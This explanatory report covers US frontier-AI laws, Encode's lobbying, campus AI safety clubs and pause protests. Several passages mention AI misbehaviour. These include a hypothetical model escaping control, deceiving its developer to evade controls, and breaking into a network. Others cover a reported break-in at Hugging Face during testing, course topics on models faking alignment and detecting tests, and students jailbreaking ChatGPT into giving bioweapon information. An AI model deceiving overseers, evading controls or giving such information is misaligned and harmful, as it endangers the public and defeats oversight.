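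Two deaths are far below the threshold of 50. But both SB 53 and RAISE separately list loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury as a "critical safety incident", which the company has to report. If other patients are still in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The ordinary report is due in New York within 72 hours, by the morning of Thursday 4 March. California allows 15 days, until 16 March. New York's office may pass the report to other governments, so California's officials could know about the deaths well before the company has to tell them. Both laws require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

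It might be much longer before the public hears anything from either state, because incident reports are exempt from public records laws and each state will publish only a yearly summary without names. If the company missed both deadlines, each state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Breaking its own safety plan could bring a further fine. Neither law requires the company to switch off the model or compensate the families, who would have to sue under ordinary law.

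If the model instead broke into the network and hurt nobody, the company would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Even then, the laws exclude deception during a test designed to bring it out. July's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models, is much closer to this second case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it in November 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleged a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which long predate SB 53. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that it was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI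 replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified.

### Did SB 1047 have to fail?

In a summary of the interview with Revanur, Qureshi presents her view as a paradox in which SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. Revanur herself was more careful, saying one could "even make the argument" that Encode had needed SB 1047 in order to pass SB 53 in the form it took.

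There is good evidence that the attempt helped. Newsom created the working group because of the veto, and the sponsors of SB 53 trace the bill's main provisions to the group's report in their letter. Revanur says the first campaign also built a working relationship with Wiener's office and made legislators familiar with the idea of regulating frontier AI.

It is much harder to show that SB 1047's failure was necessary. If Newsom had signed it, California would have had yearly audits from 2026 and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the main person left to persuade was the governor. In 2025 he received a milder bill, SB 53, which was based on advice from his own experts and came at a time of more alarm about AI. Revanur said SB 53 wasn't "an against-all-odds victory" and accepted that the mood in Sacramento had changed after companies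 released reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Her most specific claim about Encode's own contribution concerns the rules on internal use, which she says survived mainly because Encode negotiated hard against companies that wanted them removed. The rules matter because the most capable models are often ones that a company has not released. Her account is plausible, but the sponsors' letter says that the duty to manage risks from internal use directly mirrored a recommendation of the working group. Encode may have saved the provision, but it could cite a strong official source when arguing for it.

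Other people did much of the work. Wiener wrote and steered both bills. Nearly 50 organisations backed SB 53, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and the University of California, while eight business groups opposed it. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, gained some of the experience it now draws on by helping to shape SB 1047 while working for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as he told 80,000 Hours at the time.

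Revanur credits Bores and Gounardes for their leadership in New York and says that California's example made Encode's job there easier, so Encode's own effect is hard to isolate. She makes the same point about Illinois. The Illinois Senate Democrats present that state's law as the work of its sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, though each account naturally favours the people giving it.

### Do the laws matter?

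Revanur concedes that many companies were already publishing safety plans before the laws required them. She sees the "real win" as regulatory capacity, meaning the offices, staff and legal powers that a well-resourced state could use quickly if AI became more dangerous and the federal government did nothing.

New York gives Revanur the most support. Its new office can write rules as well as receive reports, and the companies fund it. By November 2026 it was registering large developers, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). California has built less oversight capacity. Its Justice Department expected to need eight staff for SB 53, at about $2 million a year, and warned that it could not do the work without new money. Those eight people would oversee companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. Revanur herself said that states often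 lack the federal government's expertise and its security for handling secrets.

Bonta's suit partly supports her, because it shows that a state can act against a frontier developer within months of an incident. But he sued under general laws that would have been available even if Encode had never sponsored a bill.

She may also be underrating the direct effect. A company can no longer quietly abandon its safety plan, because it has to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The $1 million penalty is weaker, since it amounts to 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and is negligible for the leading developers.

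Some people who want stronger laws worry that SB 53 sets too low a standard. The AI Safety Newsletter called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and Qureshi asked whether such a law might lead other governments to think weak rules are enough. Revanur answered that Illinois had just passed the audit requirement California had dropped, so the standard could keep rising. In New York, however, Hochul used SB 53 as the model for cutting RAISE back. The fines fell by 90%, and on most points RAISE now goes no further than SB 53.

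### The brief and the subpoena

While Encode was lobbying for SB 53, it was opposing OpenAI in court. OpenAI began as a non-profit and wanted to restructure its business as a for-profit company. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued to stop it. Around the start of 2025, Encode filed an amicus brief, which lets someone outside a case offer the court arguments. Revanur says Encode was one of many critics. Encode doubted that the new structure would govern the company well or give the non-profit a fair share, and thought the plan contradicted OpenAI's founding charter.

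Late that summer, with SB 53 close to passing, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home while he was having dinner with his wife and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding information. OpenAI also served one at Encode's corporate address. Revanur considered it unusual to serve an organisation's lawyer personally. She says the staff worried that OpenAI would get access to their texts and that their conversations with legislators about the bill might leak.

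Calvin described the episode in a Twitter thread that drew about 6 million views, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published a reply. OpenAI called the subpoena routine litigation and suspected that its critics were colluding with Musk, who had also publicly supported SB 1047. Encode suspected that OpenAI was trying to intimidate a group lobbying for a law the company disliked. OpenAI had stopped formally opposing SB 53, but Revanur says it was still lobbying against the bill.

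The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because the lawsuit and the bill were both reaching a decisive stage. Most of the detail about how the subpoena was served comes from Encode. Still, a company can investigate its opponent's allies without sending a deputy to a lawyer's home in the evening, and it should have known how that would look.

Encode's public reply was mild. Revanur said that OpenAI had fallen well below the standards it should hold itself to, but that the company's concern about collusion was reasonable and that it "wants to be a force for good". When Qureshi suggested that this read like appeasement, Revanur said she had wanted to publicise the incident without ending any chance of working with a company whose lobbyists Encode would meet in every state capital.

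The subpoena did not stop SB 53, which became law within weeks. Despite the brief, OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, after changing the plan so that the non-profit would keep control. Encode was one of many asking for more protection of the non-profit, so it can claim only a small part of the credit for that change.

Relations then improved. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, including the kind of audits it had opposed in California. Revanur thinks this partly vindicates her restraint, though she attributes the change to several causes, including OpenAI employees who had started paying attention to their company's politics.

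### The coalition against preemption

All the state laws would lose much of their force if Congress preempted them. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The industry argues that a company cannot sensibly build one model for 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said in December 2026 that the aim was a single harmonised standard and that conflicting rules weigh most on small firms. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his argument and that of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who thinks states have to act because Congress hasn't. The argument about small firms is weak against SB 53 and RAISE, which place most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. It is stronger against the many other state laws on chatbots, hiring and privacy.

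Encode has responded by organising people who agree on little else. Revanur lists "family-first conservatives", bereaved mothers, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who fear voice cloning, and AI safety researchers. Encode works with Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, and Adam Billen runs monthly calls with hundreds of allies. Revanur admits that opposing preemption makes this easier, because people with different aims can oppose something together more readily than they can agree on a programme. Encode sets internal limits so that it isn't drawn into supporting whatever its partners want. For example, Calvin checks children's safety bills for their effect on free speech.

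The coalition has been on the winning side. In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved to strike the proposal, and 99 senators voted to remove it (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Another attempt in Congress that December also failed. President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding.

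It is hard to say how much Encode contributed to this. A 99–1 vote suggests opposition far broader than any one group could organise. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* cites a poll in which 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters wanted Congress to put children's safety ahead of the industry's growth. Colorado's attorney general also threatened to sue over the executive order. Encode seems to have helped mainly by keeping its allies informed and in touch with one another, though the evidence for that comes largely from Encode itself.

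There have also been losses. In February 2026 the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a bill from Fiefia that closely resembled SB 53 and added plans for protecting children. Fiefia withdrew the bill but intends to reintroduce it. In May, Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI.

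The coalition could also split over a federal law limiting state AI regulation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported. It would still have let them enforce general laws that protect children and consumers. Neil Chilson, who supports light regulation, told the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) that this looked like an attempt "to build a larger tent". A parents' group could accept such a deal and lose little, while SB 53 and RAISE would disappear. Revanur replied that the other side had been too divided to offer terms that would tempt anyone away. That was true in May 2026, but her opponents may not stay divided.

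### Leading the Future

Those opponents have had plenty of money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. It opposes most AI regulation and began in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Revanur called such groups a "paper tiger" in May 2026. She argued that money sways elections when it follows public opinion or when voters aren't paying attention, and that neither was true of AI.

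Five months later Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, described Leading the Future as in serious trouble. It had spent $28.4 million, and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn $25 million after OpenAI staff protested, and a spokesman said that Conway regretted giving at all.

Of that, $8.2 million went to opposing Bores, the sponsor of RAISE, who lost his race for Congress in New York. The spending may have deprived Encode's side of one of its best-informed allies, though nobody can say whether he would have won without it. The donors did not get the policy they wanted, because the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

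### Preemption at the end of 2026

No federal statute overrides the state AI laws as of early December 2026. The most serious proposal came in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts according to most reports. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out its terms. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but not how people use it. In exchange, large developers would have faced audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, both tougher than anything in the state laws. The draft also used a threshold for catastrophe much like California's. The federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia objected to a three-year block because "three years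 is a lifetime in AI".

A narrower bill from the same pair, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws Encode has worked on. In November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan's version is close to what Encode wants, but someone would still have to decide which law is stronger when, for instance, one requires faster reporting and the other requires audits.

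Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That makes a simple ban on state laws very unlikely from January. It does not give Encode a federal law, because Democrats would still lack the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override a Trump veto. If Congress stays deadlocked, the state laws remain in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January.

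## What do campus AI safety groups do, and do they campaign?

Campus AI safety groups mostly teach and offer career help, though some have also demonstrated AI models to lawmakers or answered government consultations. They campaign openly much less than Encode does, and their organisers disagree about whether they should campaign more.

### The first clubs

The groups at Harvard and Stanford began in 2022. Many early clubs grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to calculate how to do the most good. Some people in the movement had come to rank advanced AI among the greatest dangers. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford AI Alignment, was promoting meat alternatives when he first heard that AI might destroy humanity, and he found it hard to believe. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, watched AI improve quickly and changed his mind.

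A 2023 article in the Anchorage Daily News describes his recruitment plan, which he drew as a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil and the most promising of them moving up through the trunk. His emails to student mailing lists offered free boba tea and warned that a failure to give AI human values could mean "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by mid-2023. The article reported clubs on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, and many of their leaders had grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The Harvard Crimson reported that year that Harvard's group had 35 members and that roughly 50 other students were taking its course.

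Some of this is out of date. In 2023 a reporter could still call the danger purely hypothetical. Clubs now teach evidence that models sometimes deceive the people training them, and the break-in at Hugging Face has been widely reported. Relations with academics have changed too. Mukobi had planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", but the organisers of Georgia Tech's group now seek professors out. They met individually with about eight new professors in 2025–26, and at least six academics have promised to contribute to a research centre on AI safety, according to the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*.

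### One student's route

Students usually join MIT's AI safety group through an eight-week reading course, which MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes. The course requires no background in AI and has no homework, and applications close on 23 September 2026. Starting the following week, about ten newcomers and two experienced members meet in the group's office for two-hour discussions over a free dinner.

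According to MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer version of the course starts with a self-paced introduction to machine learning and then covers the following topics in order.

| Week | Topic | What students discuss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Trends and timelines | What drives AI progress, and forecasts based on how long a task AI can complete |
| 2 | Outer alignment | Systems that pursue the goal their trainers measured instead of the one they meant |
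| 3 | Inner alignment | Systems that learn a different goal from the intended one, or only pretend to accept their training |
| 4 | Threat models | Why a system might seek power whatever its aims; bioterrorism; cyberwarfare; people's gradual loss of influence |
| 5 | Control and oversight | Monitoring systems that nobody can fully trust, and using weaker models to supervise stronger ones |
| 6 | Interpretability and evaluations | Examining a model's internal workings, and detecting whether it knows that it is in a test |
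| 7 | Governance and liability | Lawsuits for harm, control of computing hardware, and US limits on exports to China |
| 8 | Research and careers | How to choose and run experiments, and what jobs exist |

The outline does not list discrimination, surveillance or the burden of data centres, the subjects that bring many students to protests about AI. Only one week is mainly about policy. Participants in the policy course at Harvard discuss how regulators might audit frontier models for dangerous abilities. According to the AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* page, more than 100 people have applied in the past and the group has accepted about half. Berkeley's group, BASIS, adapted Harvard's policy course in autumn 2025 and opened its version with readings on the difference between AI safety and AI security.

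An MIT student who enjoys the course can apply for membership in about an hour. Members get a desk they can use at any hour, computing power for experiments and weekly research discussions. Each semester they can join a weekend retreat with the Harvard group, and between terms they can attend a machine learning bootcamp that aims to teach them to reproduce published research. The next step is usually a project with an outside mentor, often through SPAR, a research programme that many clubs recommend. These projects can lead to publications. Harvard's group, the AI Safety Student Team, counted more than 24 research papers and policy works by its members in the summer of 2024 (*AISST's 2024 Summer in Research*, 2024).

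Former members of the MIT group have gone on to work at research organisations such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, and at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others work at OpenAI and Anthropic. A student who joins a club out of fear of what these companies are building may therefore end up working for one of them, which is how the "inside game" is supposed to work.

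Most students don't get that far. Georgia Tech's organisers estimated in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that fewer than 20% of the people who take their introductory course become engaged members. In 2025–26 their technical classes kept about half their students, while their policy classes kept 85%.

### How new groups start

Universities worldwide had about 70 AI safety groups in 2024, according to *AI safety university organizing*, which summarises the views of organisers from 13 of them. A July 2026 count in *Help us launch AI safety university groups* found groups at 37 of the top 100 American universities. Figures for participants come from the individual clubs. MIT AI Alignment claims more than 300 active members and 1,300 people in its online chat. Georgia Tech's group received 359 applications for its courses in 2025–26 and accepted about 169. More than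 a quarter of the autumn applications came from people who were not students.

Clubs have usually depended on one determined founder. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, one founder recounts arriving at George Washington University in 2023 intending to study political science. Over the next year the student read about advanced AI and took an online course on governing it, then spent the summer of 2025 running public workshops on AI safety. No group on campus focused on AI policy, so the student started one.

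The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which began in July 2026, tries to find such people deliberately. Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, who each founded a university group, lead it with money from Kairos, an organisation that now handles most support for the clubs. They search LinkedIn, Reddit and online chat groups for likely founders and ask readers to refer students they know. They then hold a short call with each student to judge whether the student shares the mission, knows the subject and has the time. After that, they help the founder find partners, build a website and apply to Pathfinder, Kairos's funding and mentoring programme. For promising groups, they may do some of the organising themselves or send volunteers from other clubs.

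Their list of 36 priority universities shows how easily clubs can disappear. Many founders graduate without leaving a successor. New York University is on the list, although the 2023 press coverage named it among the campuses that had a group. The University of Pennsylvania is on it too, and in *Help (re)start AI safety at UPenn* (2026), a student trying to revive a club there that summer thanked the initiative "for pushing us to get this started".

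Howard University is also on the list, and its students planned to join the walkout that October. Students can evidently be angry about AI without an AI safety club. And once paid recruiters are looking for founders, a new club is weak evidence that students on that campus were already worried.

### How far is this advocacy?

Campus AI safety groups try to persuade students as well as teach them, as an environmental group running a course would. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team states on its *Our Mission* page that it aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Georgia Tech's organisers are changing their course to spend less time on technical papers and more on why AI safety matters. But organisers mainly want students to change their careers, and they seldom ask them to support a bill or write to a member of Congress.

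Helping people find jobs affects policy only indirectly, but the effect may be large, since someone who drafts rules inside a government office can have more influence than protesters outside it. Members of Georgia Tech's group have gone on to non-campaigning roles at the Georgia House of Representatives, the American Enterprise Institute and a fellowship that trains people for policy work.

Some campus groups have clearly engaged in public advocacy. Clubs have helped get professors to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Georgia Tech's organisers gave a conference talk arguing that developers should not publish the weights of frontier models, which someone later described as "provocative". At Harvard, a member of the safety group helped write a survey for the undergraduate association. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues,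 2024) reported that 40% of students agreed with a close paraphrase of the Center for AI Safety's statement. This result measures agreement with a famous sentence more than any view students had formed for themselves. The paper also recommended changes to the university.

Georgia Tech's group is the best example of work with legislators. In February 2025 its members went to an exhibition for Congress organised with the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, and got ChatGPT to produce information on bioweapons and reveal sensitive medical data. That spring about 12 students also spent three weeks writing responses to two federal consultations on AI strategy. By the organisers' account, neither activity involved asking a legislator to vote for anything. They valued the exhibition partly because it raised the group's standing on campus.

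Neither of Georgia Tech's yearly accounts lists a protest among the group's activities, although individual members could have gone to one. Students who want to march can join PauseAI, which recruits them separately.

The way the clubs select people also makes them poorly suited to mass action. It may help them find researchers, but it turns away people a protest would need. In a 2024 vote among organisers, nine agreed and two disagreed that a club should be selective about its introductory course, for instance by accepting fewer than half of applicants. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* goes further, citing as a model a machine learning club at Berkeley that admits about 7% of applicants and whose members spend 15 hours a week on projects and courses. It argues that serious students want to build careers and have little interest in sitting around discussing philosophy.

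### The argument over campaigning

*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, written by an organiser in early 2025, set out the arguments for and against campaigning. The most practical objection was that groups with grants from Open Philanthropy could not engage in political activity or lobbying. Kairos has since taken over most support for the clubs, so this rule may no longer apply to many of them.

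The organiser also worried that a successful student campaign could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause and put off conservative politicians. Most universities lean left, and surveys suggest that most people working on AI safety do too. Encode's experience supports this concern, because its coalition against preemption needed Republicans such as Doug Fiefia and Marsha Blackburn. The organiser advised students to present AI safety as a cause for everyone, and to consult Kairos before doing anything that might damage the field's credibility. Consulting Kairos would give a small professional organisation a good deal of influence over what students say in public.

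One argument for campaigning is that universities helped to build the civil rights and environmental movements. Georgia Tech's organisers predicted in 2025 that AI would become a major voting issue and wanted to reach politicians and community leaders before it did. Another argument is that campaigning could work faster than training first-year students for research jobs. A member of the University of Chicago's group, commenting on Georgia Tech's account, estimated that a student with no research experience needs at least three years to join an organisation that does good research. Many organisers believe dangerous AI may arrive sooner than that.

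The founders of the seeding initiative are more optimistic, and say top recruits often go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to 12 months. Both estimates could be right, since they describe different students, but most students don't benefit from the faster route.

The 2025 organiser would consider a protest in three situations: if a sensible campus group was already planning one, if a respected organisation was coordinating one nationally, or after a severe "warning shot", such as a rogue AI causing a global pandemic. July's break-in at Hugging Face was far milder. October's walkout came closer, since it was national and students were already organising it. But the organiser also wanted any protest to have a clear policy objective, which the walkout's loosely defined freeze arguably lacked. These conditions are demanding enough that a cautious club could almost always find a reason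 not to protest.

Organisers have also argued about how frankly to discuss extinction. In the 2024 vote they agreed, by nine to a half, that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk. But they rejected, by eight to three and a half, a proposal to be "as truthful as possible in your outreach", including being gloomy about the outcome. The proposal combined honesty with tone, so someone could have voted no because frightening posters put students off. Still, the result is awkward given what many organisers believe. In a comment on the same summary, a founder at the University of Buenos Aires described a gentler approach, in which the group advertised AI's general effects on society and let the readings introduce the heavier subjects. A physics professor came to learn about reducing bias in her research and encountered a much larger topic.

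### What the clubs achieve

Georgia Tech's group reported that more than 15 members took paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety over about a year, a result it called an outlier. One of them, an organiser named Parv, completed a research fellowship and became chief of staff at METR. According to an article published by the university, former members also work at the RAND Corporation and Britain's AI Security Institute.

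These are good results for a student club, but it is hard to tell how many would have happened anyway. The organisers acknowledge that nearly everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship had shown an interest in AI safety early on, so the club may have found these people more than it persuaded them. It may still have helped them, since an interested student may need introductions and a mentor. Dividing the 15 placements by the 169 people accepted that year would not give a success rate, because some of those placed had joined earlier.

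About 40 people joined the same group's self-study programme for research skills, but only two still work with the group. It expects only two of its six student research projects to produce something publishable. Participants mostly said they lacked time.

There is little evidence on whether the courses change minds. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports little difference between participants' career plans at the first session of a course at the University of British Columbia, when 22 people answered, and at the seventh, when 16 did. The people who drop out are probably the least interested, so the remaining group should look more committed even if nobody has changed their mind, which makes the flat result more discouraging. But the samples are tiny, and about seven former participants now work in AI safety. A course could change little for most people and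 still matter greatly to a few. The facilitator, who thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade, was surprised that the participants didn't seem to find it as urgent.

Supporters of the clubs often cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. The survey covered only people who entered the field, not the much larger number who attended a club and went elsewhere, so it can't show how often the clubs succeed.

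### Students who leave university

A few students have left university because of AI risk. Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and hoped to meet people interested in making AI safe. She later left, telling Forbes she was worried she "might not be alive to graduate", according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She thinks a large majority of scenarios end in human extinction. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return to MIT.

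The Chicago commenter knew of three students there who had dropped out because they wanted to make a difference while there was still time. This is a somewhat different reason, since students can think they would be more useful outside university without expecting to die before graduation. Four cases, one from a news report and three from a forum comment, can't show how common either decision is. Students who leave to work on AI safety are also much more likely to attract attention than those who share the fear and stay.

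Students who drop out because they expect transformative AI within two years give up little if they are right, but if they are wrong, they lack a qualification that many policy and research jobs require. The Chicago commenter, who thinks short timelines are much less likely than most organisers do, thought that students who stay should plan as though they have five years or more.

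## How have students and young adults joined protests to pause AI?

Students who want to protest against advanced AI usually join movements open to all ages, and older adults do much of the leading. Young people have marched, volunteered and fasted, and in two cases they were leading participants.

Young people seem to have shared the organising of these protests with older people, though the evidence is anecdotal because there seem to be no figures on members' ages. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's account of a London march, credits young people with organising it, and a group called Mad Youth Organise was one of the partners. But a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug, another of the partners, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. At a later PauseAI march, in November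 2026, the three protesters who spoke to the reporter for Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* were 24, 33 and 60.

### What PauseAI demands

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, two months after more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed an open letter asking companies to pause AI development. In its March 2026 charter, PauseAI Global (2026) calls for a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place, but says it is not asking for AI development to stop permanently.

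Under PauseAI's (2024) more detailed plan for a pause, every member of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and a new agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would approve large training runs and model releases. Developers could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only if they could guarantee its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. The operations limit is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so the rule would now cover every new frontier model. It would not affect narrow tools, such as software that looks for cancer in scans.

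Inspectors would track specialised chips, monitor energy use, visit data centres and encourage whistleblowers. PauseAI admits that this would get harder as training became cheaper. If people could one day train a dangerous model on a home computer, PauseAI would consider restricting the publication of new training methods and limiting progress in computer hardware. Those measures would affect a great deal of ordinary research, much more than people might expect from the word "pause".

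The pause might also never end. PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever learn how to control such systems, and says in that case governments should never allow anyone to train them.

### Chapters, students and the rule against breaking the law

PauseAI is a federation. Anyone can start an informal local group with approval from the national lead or an organising director. A group that shows it can run sustained campaigns may become a chapter, which has more support and responsibilities. National groups, most of them run by volunteers, lobby their own governments and can adapt the global strategy to local conditions. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded and leads, is a separate organisation.

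PauseAI seeks volunteers among students. Its guide for local organisers recommends emailing professors of computer science, political science and AI policy and asking them to forward an invitation to their classes. It also suggests that national groups hand out flyers at student fairs, which it considers "great for recruitment". PauseAI US has invited undergraduates with a few months of campus organising experience to run local groups, unpaid, for five to ten hours a week. It also offers a volunteer summer internship that fits the academic calendar.

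The sample email to professors is milder than the sample letter to climate groups, which asks for a moratorium. The email describes PauseAI as working against "dangerous and unethical misuses" of advanced AI and doesn't mention extinction or a moratorium. A student who read only the forwarded email would have to infer the group's main demand from its name.

PauseAI requires its protesters to agree to a code of conduct. They may not use violence, verbal aggression or offensive language, and they must obey every applicable law. PauseAI also asks them to talk about solutions, a rule it calls "action over doom".

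### Stop AI and civil disobedience

The rule on obeying the law split the movement. Two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The two founded Stop AI in 2024, which wants a permanent international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most mental work).

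PauseAI's and Stop AI's aims are closer than their names suggest, since PauseAI would also accept a permanent ban if the safety problem could not be solved. They differ much more over tactics. Morgan (2026), who interviewed Reichstadter, describes Stop AI's members blocking office entrances and chaining doors shut. In November 2025 someone from Stop AI's legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre. Stop AI said its members' trial would be the first in which a jury of ordinary people heard about the threat of extinction from AI.

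Stop AI's best-known members are not students. Reichstadter was 45 and had already climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Wynd Kaufmyn, who sits on the leadership council, is in her sixties. She told Morgan that the group now talks more about surveillance, job loss and autonomous weapons, because it doesn't want the message "to be all doom".

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

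Reichstadter had left Stop AI by 1 September 2025, when he began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop its work on general AI immediately. On 5 September Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, started his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Denys Sheremet, a student, travelled from Amsterdam to join him and fasted for 16 days, until 23 September.

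Trazzi and Sheremet asked for less than Reichstadter did. They wanted Google to promise to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Both gave up for health reasons before Google agreed to anything.

Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old engineering graduate in Bengaluru, fasted at the same time and streamed it on YouTube. He told ThePrint, in *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*, that he wanted binding treaties, above all between the United States and China, to halt the development of superintelligence. He feared that people might lose control of it, or that its owners would control it so well that "a handful of AI CEOs" could rule the world. By then he was on the thirteenth day of his fast and had committed to at least 18. The comments on his videos were mostly about his health.

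ThePrint named four people who took part in the fast, including a student and a 24-year-old. Both fasted as individuals rather than on behalf of a youth organisation.

### A promise with a condition

Trazzi reused the hunger strike's idea of a conditional promise in his next campaign, Stop the AI Race. Its only demand is that the head of every major AI company publicly promise to pause frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (quoted in Financial Express, 2026).

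The condition addresses what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Suppose companies A and B each get 3 points for a month in which both pause, 2 if both race, 4 for racing alone and 1 for pausing alone. A gets one more point by racing than by pausing, whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 points each when they could have had 3.

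A conditional promise changes this, because A would start again as soon as it caught B cheating. Over ten months, B would get 30 points from an honest joint pause. If B cheated and A noticed after one month, B would get 4 points for that month and 2 for each of the other nine, or 22 in total. If A took six months to notice, B would get 24 points and then 8, or 32 in total, so it would gain by cheating. The numbers are invented, but they show why the promise does little to deter cheating unless companies can check on one another quickly. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) think that would take neutral, government-backed verification.

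It is also unclear what would start the pause. If each company has promised to stop once the others have stopped, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises, because nobody has to go first. They would need to agree on a date, or on a rule that the pause begins when the last company signs. Someone would also have to decide which companies are major, what counts as frontier development and when it could resume. Understanding AI points out that leaving out such details helped Trazzi bring more people together. He told its reporter he had looked for a request that AI companies' leaders and employees "could get behind".

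The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* sets out three criticisms of the AI employees' July 2026 petition that also apply to this demand to some extent. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Trazzi's condition addresses this, since the American companies would not have to stop until the Chinese companies did, but it also lets one unwilling company anywhere prevent the pause. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the signatories that they "could just stop". This is a good objection to any chief executive who wants credit for a promise that requires nothing of them. Other critics suspect the large companies of trying to keep out smaller competitors. That criticism is weaker here because the leading companies would have to stop their own frontier work too, although a pause could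 preserve their lead.

The closest thing to a commitment came at Davos in January 2026, when a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined it, and he replied, "I think so". Trazzi counts this as a success for the hunger strike, though the answer did not commit Google to anything.

### The marches of 2026

On 28 February, PauseAI's British branch and its partners marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) wanted the companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards international regulation. Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with the power to decide how companies develop AI.

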